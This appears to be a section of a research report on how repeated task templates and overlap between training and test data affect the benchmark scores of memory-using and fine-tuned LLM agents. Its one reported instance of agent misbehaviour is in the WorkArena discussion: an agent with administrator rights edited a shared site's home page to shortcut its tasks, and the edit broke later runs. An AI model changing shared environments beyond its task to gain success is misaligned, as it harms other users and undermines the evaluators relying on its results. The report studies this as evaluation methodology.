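The effect of retrieving more trajectories also depended on their task type. With one, two and four trajectories of the matching types, success on hard ALFWorld tasks was 33.9%, 47.0% and 62.8%. With the same numbers from the easy types, it was 5.5%, 11.5% and 7.1%. This pattern would be expected if near-copies were the main source of success. By contrast, Patel and colleagues found that scores on WorkBench stayed flat when they gave agents more demonstrations.

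However, the 35-point difference between matching and other task types probably overstates what near-copies contribute. Removing a whole task type also removes examples of actions that only that type needs, such as heating an object. The agent's prompt listed the available actions, but a list doesn't show when or in what order to use them. Testing the agent with a memory of different tasks that also involve heating would have separated the two effects.

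The result also comes from a model that solved almost nothing unaided. Matching trajectories in the prompt help little if the model can't follow them, and other small models benefited to very different degrees. On the hard ALFWorld tasks, Gemma 3-4B reached 4.9% with matching trajectories and Qwen 2.5-7B reached 70.5%.

### Memories built to contain siblings

Some researchers deliberately fill an agent's memory with sibling tasks to test whether it can reuse what it has learned. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with part of WebArena in *PlugMem*, which turns past runs into short facts and instructions, such as how to find a product's lowest price by searching, sorting by price and checking the variants. Before each new task, PlugMem retrieves the relevant facts and instructions and condenses them to about 300 tokens.

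The experiment had two stages. In the first, the agent, which used GPT-4o, attempted one task from each template that had several, and PlugMem stored its runs. Yang and colleagues then recorded human solutions for tasks that the agent had failed and added them to the memory. In the second stage, the agent attempted the remaining tasks while the memory stayed fixed. These included tasks from templates with only one task, for which the memory held no example from the same template.

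The design allows an unplanned comparison because each task in the first stage was the first from its template, so any gain came without another task from that template in memory. The table shows success rates in percent, including those for a version of the second stage without the human solutions.

| Test tasks | Memory | Shopping | GitLab | Several sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First instances | None | 42.1 | 37.8 | 20.0 |
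| | PlugMem, no siblings yet | 52.6 | 51.4 | 20.0 |
| Remaining instances | None | 43.6 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| | PlugMem, agent's own runs | 52.3 | 51.0 | 18.4 |
| | PlugMem, human solutions added | 58.4 | 55.2 | 21.6 |
| | Raw trajectories, human solutions added | 42.3 | 41.3 | 18.4 |

PlugMem added 10.5 points on shopping and 13.6 on GitLab when its memory held no sibling tasks. When the memory held the agent's own runs on siblings, the gains were 8.7 and 11.8 points, so those runs brought no visible extra benefit. Human solutions to siblings then added 6.1 points on shopping and 4.2 on GitLab. One would expect near-copies to help here, since the humans had solved siblings that the agent had failed, but the solutions could also have taught the agent more about the websites in general.

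PlugMem's gain in the first stage is only four more completed tasks out of 38 on shopping and five out of 37 on GitLab, so the difference between the stages is too uncertain to rule out a moderate sibling effect. Reporting the single-task templates separately in the second stage would give a better comparison, because the agent would have the same finished memory for both groups.

Unlike in ALFWorld, raw trajectories gave almost no benefit here, even though the memory contained siblings and human solutions. One possible reason is the length of the trajectories. The retrieved web trajectories averaged 8,733 tokens, and Yang and colleagues stored only the first ten steps of each, so the end of a solution could be missing. The form of a memory therefore also affects whether an agent can use a near-copy.

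*Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) has even more overlap between test tasks and past experience. Its WebArena test set has 88 tasks, sampled to preserve the distribution of intents, and the other 724 are available for the memory. If the sampling within templates was random, a test task from a template with three instances would have a 99% chance that at least one other task from its template was available for the memory. The scores therefore measure how well an agent performs when it has already seen nearly every kind of task in the test set.

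The overlap is complete in *Beyond Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces MOBIMEM, a memory for phone agents. The memory stored 116 experience templates for AndroidWorld's 116 tasks. Each template separates a task's fixed steps from the values that vary. When a new request comes in, a model retrieves the best match and fills in the values, much like the slot-filling baseline for text-to-SQL.

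The success rates of four agents rose by between 10.5% and 50.3% in relative terms, where a rise from 20% to 30% counts as 50%. These gains measure how well each agent follows stored instructions for tasks that the memory covers. Liu and colleagues also report larger gains on "out-of-distribution" tasks in real apps (44.1%) than on familiar ones (22.0%), but they use this term for tasks outside the model's training data, and the memory may still have contained a matching template.

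### What summaries leave out

Patel and colleagues suspected leakage because raw examples helped more than written lessons. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage in a setting where the agent answers questions about past conversations and needs no solutions to earlier tasks. The study compared 11 memory systems with simple retrieval, which searches the original conversation for relevant passages. Across three benchmarks and three models, the memory system scored lower than simple retrieval in 90 of 99 comparisons.

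The study tested PlugMem, and some of PlugMem's developers took part. PlugMem scored below simple retrieval in seven of nine comparisons. On the LongMemEval benchmark with GPT-5.6 Luna, it scored 70.0%, compared with 90.0% for retrieval in two rounds. The original PlugMem study had found the opposite on the same benchmark, with 75.1% for PlugMem and 63.6% for simple retrieval. The two studies used different models and retrieval settings, so how useful a memory system appears depends heavily on how well the evaluator sets up simple retrieval.

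He and colleagues traced part of the problem to lost information. They checked a sample of facts from the conversations against PlugMem's memory and found that 79.6% were stored intact. Another 16.0% had lost some or most of their content, and 4.4% had no corresponding entry. Even when a fact was stored, the system could fail to find it because the summary had reworded it, mixed it with unrelated material or split it across several entries.

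For tool-use agents, the equivalent would be a summary that leaves out the required "#" in an order number. The main results of He and colleagues concern conversations, so they don't show how often this happens to agents. But they make it more plausible that raw demonstrations can beat summaries even without repeated task formats.

### Lessons from invented tasks

An agent can also build a memory without seeing any of the benchmark's tasks. Edy, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Daedalus*, had one agent explore the software, invent a task and complete it to show that it was possible. A second agent attempted the task. After each failure, a model wrote or revised advice, and the second agent tried again with the advice in its prompt. The advice entered the memory only if the agent then succeeded three times in a row. If a task was too easy or too hard to produce any advice, the first agent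 revised the task.

At the end, a model merged all the advice into one list, which the agent received in full before every test task. The agent didn't search for the most similar past task, so the list had to be useful across the whole benchmark. Edy and colleagues also ran the same procedure on the benchmarks' own training tasks. The table gives average success rates in percent over five runs.

| Benchmark | No memory | Advice from invented tasks | Advice from the benchmark's training tasks |
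|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, normal test set | 44.3 | 60.2 | 60.8 |
| τ²-bench retail | 57.5 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
| AutomationBench, operations | 31.7 | 36.0 | 40.0 |

On AppWorld, invented tasks produced a gain of 15.9 points, nearly as much as the 16.5 from real training tasks. This fits the finding that demonstrations there help mostly by teaching the agent how the apps work. On the other two benchmarks, real training tasks produced gains 2.5 and 4.0 points larger than invented ones. Recurring formats could explain part of those differences, but both are small relative to the variation between runs.

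Invented tasks can still resemble the test tasks. An agent exploring an online shop is likely to come up with order cancellations and address changes, which τ²-bench's customers also request. Edy and colleagues found that models ranked in much the same order on their generated tasks as on the official test sets. The comparison therefore shows that an agent can do without the benchmark's own training tasks, but it doesn't rule out that similarity to the test tasks helps.

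Experience from the benchmark's training tasks didn't always help. On AutomationBench, two other memory methods that learned from those tasks scored 19.1% and 26.3%, while the agent with no memory scored 31.7%. A third, ExpeL, which extracts general lessons by comparing successful and failed attempts, scored 42.6%.

### Less room for gains with stronger models

Edy and colleagues also gave the AppWorld advice to models from different developers. GPT-5.4-mini, which completed 44.3% of the tasks without memory, gained between 11.4 and 16.8 percentage points, depending on which models produced the advice. DeepSeek-V4-Flash started at 80.6% and gained between 3.0 and 8.3 points. In the 2025 demonstration study, GPT-4o started at 35.1% on the same test set and gained 30.7 points, which is more than a model starting at 80.6% can gain.

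The gains look more alike when measured as a share of the tasks each model failed without the advice. The advice removed 15% to 43% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's failures and 20% to 30% of GPT-5.4-mini's. So the smaller gain in points doesn't necessarily mean a strong model makes worse use of advice.

MOBIMEM found a similar pattern. The weakest of the four agents improved by 50.3%, whereas Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B improved by 21% to 22%. Liu and colleagues found that these two general-purpose models benefited most from concrete instructions about where to tap, because they struggled to work out an app's interface by reasoning alone. GUI-Owl-7B, a model specialized in operating apps, gained more from high-level plans.

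As models improve, template overlap should add fewer points to scores on existing benchmarks, except where the software has quirks that even a strong model can't guess.

### The effect of step limits

Hajimiri and colleagues report that the gains from memory can vanish when an agent without memory gets more steps, which suggests a rival explanation for those gains. Benchmarks usually stop an agent after a fixed number of steps. An agent without memory may use many of them to explore, and run out before it finishes a task it could have solved. Remembering where to look would then raise the success rate mainly by saving steps.

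Memory tends to shorten runs. AWM's agent averaged 5.9 steps per WebArena task, compared with 7.9 for the baseline. On AppWorld, two well-chosen trajectories given as demonstrations cut GPT-4o's average from 21.9 steps to 11.5. The average run without demonstrations was well under AppWorld's 50-step limit, but some difficult tasks may still have reached it. The PlugMem experiments allowed only 20 steps, so it is more of a concern there that memory may have helped by keeping runs within the limit.

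An evaluator can test this by raising the limit until the plain agent's success rate stops increasing, and then adding the memory. Any remaining gain would come from tasks that the agent could not have solved by exploring for longer. Running the same test with and without near-copies of the test tasks in the memory would also show whether they help agents solve more tasks or only solve them faster. A tight limit probably exaggerates the benefit of near-copies in particular, because they offer the most direct route to a solution.

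## Results from agents trained on benchmark tasks

Once a model has been trained on a template, evaluators cannot remove it from the weights the way they can remove a demonstration from a prompt. To measure how much a trained agent's score depends on familiar templates, researchers have to compare its results on test tasks whose templates appeared in training with its results on those whose templates did not. Few have done so, and two high-scoring phone agents were trained on the same templates that their benchmark uses for testing.

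### How training absorbs a template

In supervised fine-tuning, a program shows the model recorded solutions and adjusts the weights so that each recorded action becomes more probable. For one trajectory, it reduces the loss

L = −Σ over steps t of log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where sₜ is everything the agent sees before step t, including the instruction, aₜ is the recorded action, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model gives to that action.

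If the training set holds 20 instances of "Cancel all future meetings with {name}", the model can't reduce the loss on all of them by memorizing one name, such as "carlos", so it learns to copy the name from the instruction. The order of the calls hardly changes between instances, so memorizing that order does reduce the loss on all 20. The memorized order is also most of what the model needs for the same task with the name Yuki.

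In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the tasks itself, and the program reinforces whatever led to success. Most of the agents below use a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which runs several attempts at one task and gives each attempt an advantage:

A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The program then makes the actions in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable. If the successful attempts searched the calendar a second time and the failed ones didn't, the agent learns to search a second time, even if no demonstration showed this.

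Random names and dates stop an agent from repeating a stored answer, but not a stored procedure. *K²-Agent* (Wu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent that keeps written notes on each type of task. Its first notes on recording an audio clip, taken from one demonstration, told it to type the filename "presentation_fGwr.m4a", which failed when a task asked for a different name. The final notes had a placeholder for the filename but kept details that help with every instance, such as what the record button looks like and that the agent must clear the default name before typing. Fine-tuning can store the same kind of knowledge in the weights, where people can't read it.

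### WebArena-Lite

*VisualAgentBench* (2024) introduced WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 test tasks selected and refined from WebArena's 812, excluding tasks that span several websites. Some later studies train on the other 647, an instance-level split.

The original WebArena-Lite training set was different. Five of the benchmark's developers wrote about 40 task prototypes with blanks to fill in, and a script to solve each one. They used these to generate 1,186 training examples, roughly 30 per prototype. Two agents "trained for WebArena-Lite" may therefore have been trained on quite different tasks.

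In *Learning to Contextualize Web Pages for Enhanced Decision Making by LLM Agents* (2025), 117 of the 165 WebArena test tasks (71%) share a template with the study's training tasks. If those training tasks came from the other 647 WebArena tasks, training on all 647 would give an overlap of at least 71%, because extra training tasks can only add matches. No one appears to have published how many templates are in both the training and test sets. Counts of WebArena's templates also differ, with 190 in this study and 241 in others.

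Reporting the two groups separately would be an easy improvement, although the comparison would be rough with only 48 tasks. At success rates around 40%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 16 percentage points.

Agents can score poorly even when their training and test tasks overlap. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small open models on 20,000 recorded steps, and the agents completed only 5.5% to 7.3% of WebArena-Lite. Training in a simulation, where a language model simulated the websites and generated variations on a set of seed tasks, raised this to between 9.1% and 14.5%. In one configuration, removing the variations lowered success from 13.3% to 7.3%, a difference of ten test tasks. The variations may be much like new instances of a template, but they also give the agent more practice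 in general. Agents trained on WebShop, a simulated online shop, did better on WebArena than agents fine-tuned on WebArena itself, so general skill at using websites seems to have mattered more for these weak agents than familiarity with the templates.

Training and test data can still overlap when an agent is trained on one benchmark and tested on another. *WebGym* (2026) gathers tasks from ten existing collections and separates training and test data by task and by website. It doesn't hold out whole benchmarks, because many of them share websites or task patterns.

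### New goals and new tasks

In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) come closest to the comparison needed here. They distinguish held-out goals, which are new random instances of tasks the agent trained on, from held-out tasks, which are absent from training. Their "task" is roughly a template. On WorkArena, they trained on 24 tasks and held out 7. On MiniWoB++, a collection of small web exercises such as picking a date or filling in a form, they trained on 99 and held out 23.

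A large "teacher" model first solved training tasks, and a small model from the same family learned from the teacher's successful runs. The small model then practised by itself, using GRPO for Llama and a simpler method for Qwen that fine-tunes a model on its own successes. Each cell in the table gives the success rate in percent on held-out goals, followed by the rate on held-out tasks.

| Benchmark | Small model | Before training | After learning from the teacher | After practice as well | Teacher |
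|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.3 / 4.2 | 28.4 / 26.4 | 35.4 / 28.8 | 36.0 / 44.0 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.2 / 10.0 | 25.0 / 21.0 | 32.5 / 25.0 | 33.3 / 27.0 |
| MiniWoB++ | Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 / 36.4 | 55.2 / 56.7 | 67.2 / 63.3 | 63.2 / 61.9 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.8 / 37.0 | 57.0 / 56.5 | 65.0 / 61.5 | 61.0 / 59.0 |

After both stages, the agents scored 6.6 and 7.5 points lower on held-out tasks than on held-out goals on WorkArena, and 3.9 and 3.5 points lower on MiniWoB++. Their total improvement on held-out tasks was still 55% to 91% of their improvement on held-out goals.

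The practice stage was more specific to the training tasks. Across the four rows, it added 7 to 12 points on held-out goals but only 2.4 to 6.6 on held-out tasks. Each gain compares scores on the same tasks before and after practice, so differences in difficulty between the two test sets matter less here than in the final scores. However, Vattikonda and colleagues chose which version of each model to report by its score on held-out goals, which may have slightly inflated that score.

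The size of the gap on WorkArena is uncertain because the trained and held-out tasks differ in difficulty, and which set is harder depends on the model. The Llama teacher scored 8 points higher on the held-out tasks than on the trained ones. Its student matched it on the trained tasks but was still 15 points behind on the held-out ones, so adjusting for the teacher's scores widens the student's gap from 6.6 points to 14.6. The untrained small Llama did worse on the held-out tasks, and adjusting for its scores instead narrows the gap to 2.5 points. There are also only seven held-out tasks, so each one counts for 14 points. Vattikonda and colleagues report that 14 of WorkArena's 33 tasks remained completely unsolved, so a different choice of seven could easily have changed the result.

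The held-out tasks are also close to the trained ones. Six of the seven have an obvious relative in the training set:

| Held-out task | A related training task |
|---|---|
| Order an Apple Watch | Order an iPad mini |
| Order a developer laptop | Order a sales laptop |
| Sort the asset list | Sort the hardware list |
| Filter the incident list | Filter the hardware list |
| Create a user | Create an incident |
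| Find the minimum or maximum in a chart | Find a value in a chart |

Only the task of impersonating another user has no close counterpart. Some of the tasks also vary little between instances. According to *WorkArena* (2024), the Apple Watch order has ten possible instances, and a script can complete it in four actions. The gap of 4 to 8 points is therefore an estimate of how much an agent loses when it moves to a similar template. I expect a larger loss on tasks that need an unfamiliar plan. *Learning to Contextualize Web Pages for Enhanced Decision Making by LLM Agents* divides WorkArena more strictly, with 13 task types for training, 14 unseen types, and 6 more that make up list filtering, an entirely unseen category.

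Vattikonda and colleagues found another kind of dependence between tasks. Some of their agents had administrator rights, and during long training runs one learned to put a link to the order form on its home page instead of going through the catalogue. The change stayed in place after the run, and other agents later failed because the pages had changed. A template-level split can't prevent this, so the evaluator has to reset the software between runs.

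### Phone agents trained on AndroidWorld's own templates

Two teams each trained a phone agent on instances of AndroidWorld's 116 templates other than the test instances. Both teams describe their training and test data as separate, although the two sets share templates.

| | MobileRL | K²-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| What training changes | The weights of one model | Written notes for a large planning model, and the weights of a small model that carries out each step |
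| AndroidWorld data | 2,000 tasks, made by varying the values and starting states of the test tasks | 103 human demonstrations for the 116 task types |
| What keeps test tasks apart | Removal of tasks with the same content and starting state as a test task | Different random seeds |
| Success rate | 72.0% or 80.2%, depending on the model | 76.1% |

*MobileRL* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does not say how the 2,000 tasks divide among the templates, but they average 17 per test template. The agents learned first from human demonstrations and other recorded data, then through reinforcement learning. The researchers also tested the agents on AndroidLab, another phone benchmark, with 138 tasks. The table shows success rates in percent.

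| Model | Benchmark | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | AndroidWorld | 27.6 | 56.8 | 72.0 |
| | AndroidLab | 10.1 | 38.7 | 42.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | AndroidWorld | 7.7 | 66.2 | 80.2 |
| | AndroidLab | 10.1 | 45.0 | 53.6 |

The reinforcement-learning stage added 15.2 and 14.0 points on AndroidWorld, but only 3.8 and 8.6 on AndroidLab. Familiar templates could explain part of this difference, because a model generated new training tasks for AndroidLab's apps and people checked that these tasks didn't overlap with the test. But the training signal was also less accurate for AndroidLab, where Xu and colleagues used a model that judged 86% of runs correctly, whereas AndroidWorld's rules determine success exactly.

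The GLM result is evidence that the model also learned general skills from practice on AndroidWorld. Xu and colleagues found that the model did best when its reinforcement learning used only AndroidWorld tasks, and they report the best version of each model. GLM's 8.6-point gain on AndroidLab therefore apparently came without any practice on AndroidLab tasks.

Accuracy on AndroidControl, a test based on recorded screens, fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points after reinforcement learning, which did not use the test. This could be a sign of specialization. However, the test compares the agent's action with the recorded one, so an agent also loses points for taking a different route to the goal.

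K²-Agent relies more explicitly on familiar templates. After a failed attempt, the planning model finds the error and corrects its notes for that type of task. It stops after ten revisions or three successes in a row. At test time, it uses the notes for the matching type. In a simpler version of the agent, with one model doing everything, the notes raised the success rate from 35.3% to 58.6%. Wu and colleagues also gave the notes to other models, which improved as well. The test tasks still came from the types that the notes describe, so this experiment tests whether the knowledge transfers to other models but not whether it transfers to other types of task.

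The small model that carries out the steps was trained on 606 single actions, and its skill depends less on AndroidWorld. Without further training, it scored 91.3% on ScreenSpot-v2, which tests whether a model can locate the right element on a screen. But locating elements is only part of completing a task, so this score is weak evidence of performance on new procedures.

Neither AndroidWorld score shows how the agents would do on a template they hadn't practised. A researcher could find out by training one agent on 58 of the templates and a second on the other 58, then testing both on new instances of all 116. Each template would be familiar to one agent and new to the other, so differences in difficulty between the two halves would cancel out.

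### LOOP on AppWorld

An agent trained with LOOP, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2025, completed 71.3% of the tasks in AppWorld's normal test set and 45.7% of those in its challenge set. AppWorld's training and test sets share no templates, so an agent trained on a benchmark's own tasks can score high without template overlap. The training set has only 90 tasks from 30 scenarios, so the agent didn't need many templates either.

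Harder tasks and unfamiliar apps both contribute to the 25.6-point drop on the challenge set, but these scores don't show how much of it each one explains. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, a GPT-4o agent prompted with one hand-written example lost 34% of its score, compared with 36% for the LOOP agent. This rough comparison suggests that training didn't make the LOOP agent unusually dependent on familiar apps. But GPT-4o's example didn't cover the new apps either, so its drop isn't due to difficulty alone.

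### The same tasks in different apps

Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, isolated the effect of the app by keeping the task the same and changing the software. Their benchmark, AnyAppBench, has 100 task templates for phones. Forty-eight keep the purpose of an AndroidWorld task, and 52 are new, such as forwarding a message thread or adding a world clock. Each template works both in an app that AndroidWorld uses and in several other apps of the same kind, with 41 new apps in total. The instruction, values and success condition stay the same across apps. For example, "Set an alarm for 6:00 PM" requires an active alarm at that time in whichever clock app the agent is given.

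The first row of the table gives the average success rates, in percent, of all 13 agents. The next two rows are averages calculated from the individual results, and the last is one of the five models specially trained to operate screens.

| Agents | AndroidWorld template, original app | New template, original app | AndroidWorld template, new apps | New template, new apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 46.0 | 45.2 | 32.7 | 31.4 |
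| Five models trained to operate screens | 37.4 | 31.8 | 24.8 | 22.3 |
| Five general-purpose models | 44.5 | 48.4 | 31.1 | 33.3 |
| UI Voyager-4B | 53.9 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 19.1 |

Changing the app lowered the agents' scores by an average of 13.3 points on AndroidWorld's templates and 13.8 on new ones. Changing the template within the original apps lowered them by less than a point. The agents appear to benefit greatly from familiarity with the app, but not visibly from familiarity with the template.

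The average combines opposite results from two kinds of model. In the original apps, the five screen-trained models did 5.6 points better on AndroidWorld's templates than on new ones, while the five general-purpose models did 4.0 points worse. If the general-purpose models did worse because AndroidWorld's templates are slightly harder, the screen-trained models had an advantage of almost 10 points on them. Such an advantage would be expected if some of the screen-trained models had practised on AndroidWorld, but Tran and colleagues point out that the training data of most of the agents is unknown. The advantage also comes largely from UI Voyager-4B. The other four screen-trained models averaged 33.2% on AndroidWorld's templates and 33.9% on new ones.

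UI Voyager-4B scored 30.7 points higher on AndroidWorld's templates in the original apps, but only 9.5 points higher in new apps. Its advantage therefore depended mostly on the familiar task and the familiar app appearing together. A procedure learned from screens would produce this pattern, since much of it is where to tap in one particular app.

Part of the 13-point drop may be due to the new apps being harder to use, rather than unfamiliar. Tran and colleagues checked that a person could complete every task in every app with the same basic actions, but they did not check that the apps were equally easy to use, and they deliberately chose apps with varied interfaces. Success rates differed widely among the new apps. General-purpose models also did worse, with Gemini-3.1-Pro falling from 81.1% to 52.1% on AndroidWorld's templates, although such models may have learned about the original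 apps from their pretraining data.

Tran and colleagues also tested whether a general plan would help. Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote a short list of sub-goals from the instruction alone, without seeing the app, and five agents attempted the tasks with and without it. The list raised success by 3.2 points in five categories of app and lowered it by 3.5 in the other five. Such a list may include opening the alarm list, adding an alarm and saving it, but the agent still has to find the right buttons. An agent that works through APIs can read the names and descriptions of unfamiliar functions instead of searching a screen, so changing apps may reduce its success less than these results suggest.

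## Whether repeated task formats are a flaw or a realistic feature

Much office and customer-service work is repetitive. A shop's customers ask to cancel orders every day, so it is useful for an agent to learn from past cancellations how to handle the next one. If the shop wants to know how well the agent will do this job, testing it on new instances of familiar requests makes sense. A template-level split could even mislead the shop, because its test set would contain only kinds of request that rarely come up there.

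The argument that repeated task formats are a realistic feature holds if the job's requests repeat about as much as the benchmark's and if nobody uses the score to make claims about other work.

### How repetitive real requests are

Several studies have measured how concentrated real requests are. Gupta, Ayinampudi and colleagues (2026), in *What Students Actually Ask*, analysed nine weeks of queries to an online internship programme's help desk. *One System to Rule them All* (2021) covers a month of requests to customer-service chatbots at Colombian companies. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, classified what people asked the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser to do. Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations with its chatbot using O*NET, the US government's catalogue of job tasks.

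| Data | Concentration |
|---|---|
| 4,093 help-desk queries | 114 stored answers resolved 21% |
| 506,823 requests to 28 company chatbots | 11 intents shared between companies covered 38% |
| Requests from 100,000 users of the Comet agent | 10 of 90 task types covered 55% |
| Claude.ai conversations, February 2026 | The 10 most common job tasks covered 19% |

Most of these categories are much broader than templates. The Comet classification has only four task types for calendars, so cancelling all meetings with Carlos and cancelling Friday's meetings before 10:30 would probably count as the same type. The chatbot intents include greetings and yes-or-no answers, which aren't tasks. Requests can therefore be highly concentrated in a few such categories even if few of them repeat a template.

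The help-desk data are closer to template-level evidence, but they are mixed. Questions about certificates and offer letters made up 57% of the queries that stored answers resolved. But Gupta and colleagues examined 2,664 queries that people had answered without a stored answer, and only 8% closely matched the wording of a query that a stored answer had resolved. The comparison relied on shared words, so it would have missed many paraphrases.

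At least 20% of help-desk queries asked how a pending submission was progressing. A stored answer can't help with these because the status varies by person and by day. An agent with a function for looking up submissions could handle most of them the same way, changing only the name and the document. For such an agent, a fifth of the queries might therefore come from a few templates.

Even where real requests repeat, benchmarks may not reproduce how often each kind occurs. *Intent Induction from Conversations for Task-Oriented Dialogue Track at DSTC 11* (2023) describes customer-support conversations in insurance, banking and finance in which a few intents were very common and many were rare. The track's designers distributed intents more evenly in the test set, partly because rare intents can matter as much as common ones. WorkBench has ten instances of each template, whereas a real office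 would have hundreds of some requests and only one of others.

This difference can change the score considerably. Suppose an agent completes 60% of requests in familiar formats and 40% of those in new ones. It would score about 60% on a random split of WorkBench, where nearly every test task has a near-copy in training. In an office where half the requests were in new formats, it would complete only 50%.

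The mix of requests also changes over time. The ten most common job tasks fell from 24% to 19% of Claude.ai conversations in about three months, partly because coding work moved to Anthropic's API. Anthropic had earlier reported that the share of the ten most common tasks rose from 28% to 32% among the API's business customers. Yang and colleagues found that Comet users tended to stay with the same topics in the short term but gradually shifted from travel and media towards work, learning and careers. A random split mixes old and new requests, so it can't show how well an agent handles such a shift.

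If a job is extremely repetitive, the shop should also run a simple script, like the slot-filling baseline for text-to-SQL, on common requests and compare its results with the agent's. If the agent does no better than the script, only its results on less common requests could justify paying for it.

### Matching the held-out set to the claim

Even if the shop's requests match the benchmark's, a high score is evidence only of how well an agent handles this mix of requests, not of how well it would handle new uses of the APIs or unfamiliar APIs.

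Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, propose that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more its test data should differ from its training data. They distinguish four levels of generality and review 17 agent benchmarks to check whether each has a suitable held-out set. The examples in the table apply these levels to a calendar agent.

| Level | Example of a claim | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable held-out set |
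|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | It can cancel the next departing colleague's meetings | New samples from the same distribution | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | It can still do this after the calendar software changes | Samples from a different distribution | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | It can handle any office request | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| General-purpose | It can do office work and control a robot | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

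The count was generous because a benchmark qualified even if its developers had only said they intended to create a suitable set. Seven of the 17 had no held-out set and no stated plan for one. In many cases Kapoor and colleagues had to guess which level the developers intended.

An instance-level split provides enough evidence for a distribution-specific claim. A template-level split provides stronger evidence, but it may not be enough for a domain-general claim, because two templates can be very similar, whereas the tasks Kapoor and colleagues have in mind are as broad as booking a flight or placing an order.

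Kapoor and colleagues' main example is SteP, a web agent with 14 hand-written workflows for WebArena. To open a Reddit user's profile, SteP adds "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. This works for any user until the site changes its address format. Kapoor and colleagues accept that hand-written workflows suit the developers' aim of combining procedures for tasks known in advance. But SteP's leaderboard score of 35.8% can mislead someone choosing an agent for other web tasks about how well it would do on them.

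### Benchmarks that repeat tasks on purpose

A benchmark needs related tasks to measure whether an agent learns from experience, because past tasks can't help if they have nothing in common with new ones. *LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) is built around such relationships. It has 500 database tasks, 500 operating-system tasks and 396 tasks that query a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. Each task requires a known set of skills, such as sorting results by one column or deleting records.

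The benchmark's measure of how related two tasks are simplifies to 2s / (a + b), where a and b are the numbers of skills the tasks require and s is the number they share. For example, if one task requires four skills and another requires only two of those four, they score 4/6, or about 0.67. Related tasks can still have quite different goals, so sharing skills is a looser kind of repetition than sharing a template.

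The agent attempts the tasks in a fixed order, with its most recent successful trajectories in the prompt. The table shows its success rate (%) on the database tasks by the number of trajectories in the prompt.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 41 | 73 | 75 | 78 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 81 | 83 | 86 | 88 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 | 71 | 76 | 74 | Out of memory |
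| Qwen2.5-32B | 82 | 77 | 71 | 72 | Out of memory |

The small Llama model gained 59 points, but the similarly small Qwen2.5-7B scored 74% without any experience and gained almost nothing. Since the trajectories were the most recent successes rather than the most similar ones, much of Llama's gain may have come from learning how to format and submit an answer. Zheng and colleagues list format violations and failure to submit an answer among the common errors. On operating-system tasks, Llama improved only from 43% to 50%.

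*EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates memory within one task from memory that carries over between tasks, and factual knowledge from knowledge of how to act. Its test of the combination closest to this report's subject used 50 tool-use tasks in each of four domains: file systems, vehicle control, trading and travel booking. The memory grew as the agent worked through a domain and was reset before the next.

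Without memory, an agent based on DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 45% across the four domains. Retrieving past cases by embedding similarity raised this to 65.5%. On tool use, the three retrieval methods had the best average rank of any family of memory methods, which Wang and colleagues attribute to recurring API calls and parameters. But ReasoningBank, which stores reasoning strategies from past runs, had the highest four-domain average of any memory method, at 68.5%. Copying similar cases is therefore probably not the only way to benefit from related tasks.

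The wrong kind of memory could also do harm, as when a method called ACE cut success on the trading tasks from 54% to 14%. Wang and colleagues also built a memory in one domain, froze it and tested it in another. The memory helped more consistently between tool-use domains than between types of household task in ALFWorld. They suggest that tool-use tasks share general steps, such as checking the state of the software before the next call.

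### Transfer to other roles

The AFTER benchmark tests more directly how widely lessons from earlier tasks apply. It was introduced in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) and has 382 workplace tasks for six roles, such as project manager and data scientist. Each task comes with one or more of 22 skills, which are written instructions for work such as handling PDF files or querying databases. A model revises these instructions after examining runs on training tasks. Researchers can then test the revised instructions on other tasks in the same role, in another role, or with another model.

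The PDF skill became specialized for the role whose tasks were used to revise it. Revising it on project managers' tasks improved results on those tasks by 11.7 points, and revising it on data scientists' tasks improved results on theirs by 6.2. When Belikova and colleagues swapped the two versions, each did 4.8 to 7.5 points worse on the other role's tasks. Project managers mostly need summaries of PDF files, whereas data scientists need to extract data from them. An agent can therefore improve at a familiar job and get worse at another that uses the same skill. The result covers only one skill and two roles, so it doesn't establish how common such losses are.

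Belikova and colleagues also compared five ways of revising the PDF, spreadsheet and presentation skills, using either narrow or more diverse experience. The table gives the change in the average share of checks passed, in percentage points, first on training tasks and then on test tasks.

| Method | Narrow experience | Diverse experience |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | −1.7 / +0.4 | −2.5 / +8.3 |
| Hermes | +3.6 / −1.4 | +3.7 / +18.0 |
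| Memento | −12.7 / +0.1 | +3.8 / +2.0 |
| MemP | +13.9 / +2.5 | +7.3 / 0.0 |
| EvoSkill | +14.9 / −2.7 | −5.7 / −3.9 |

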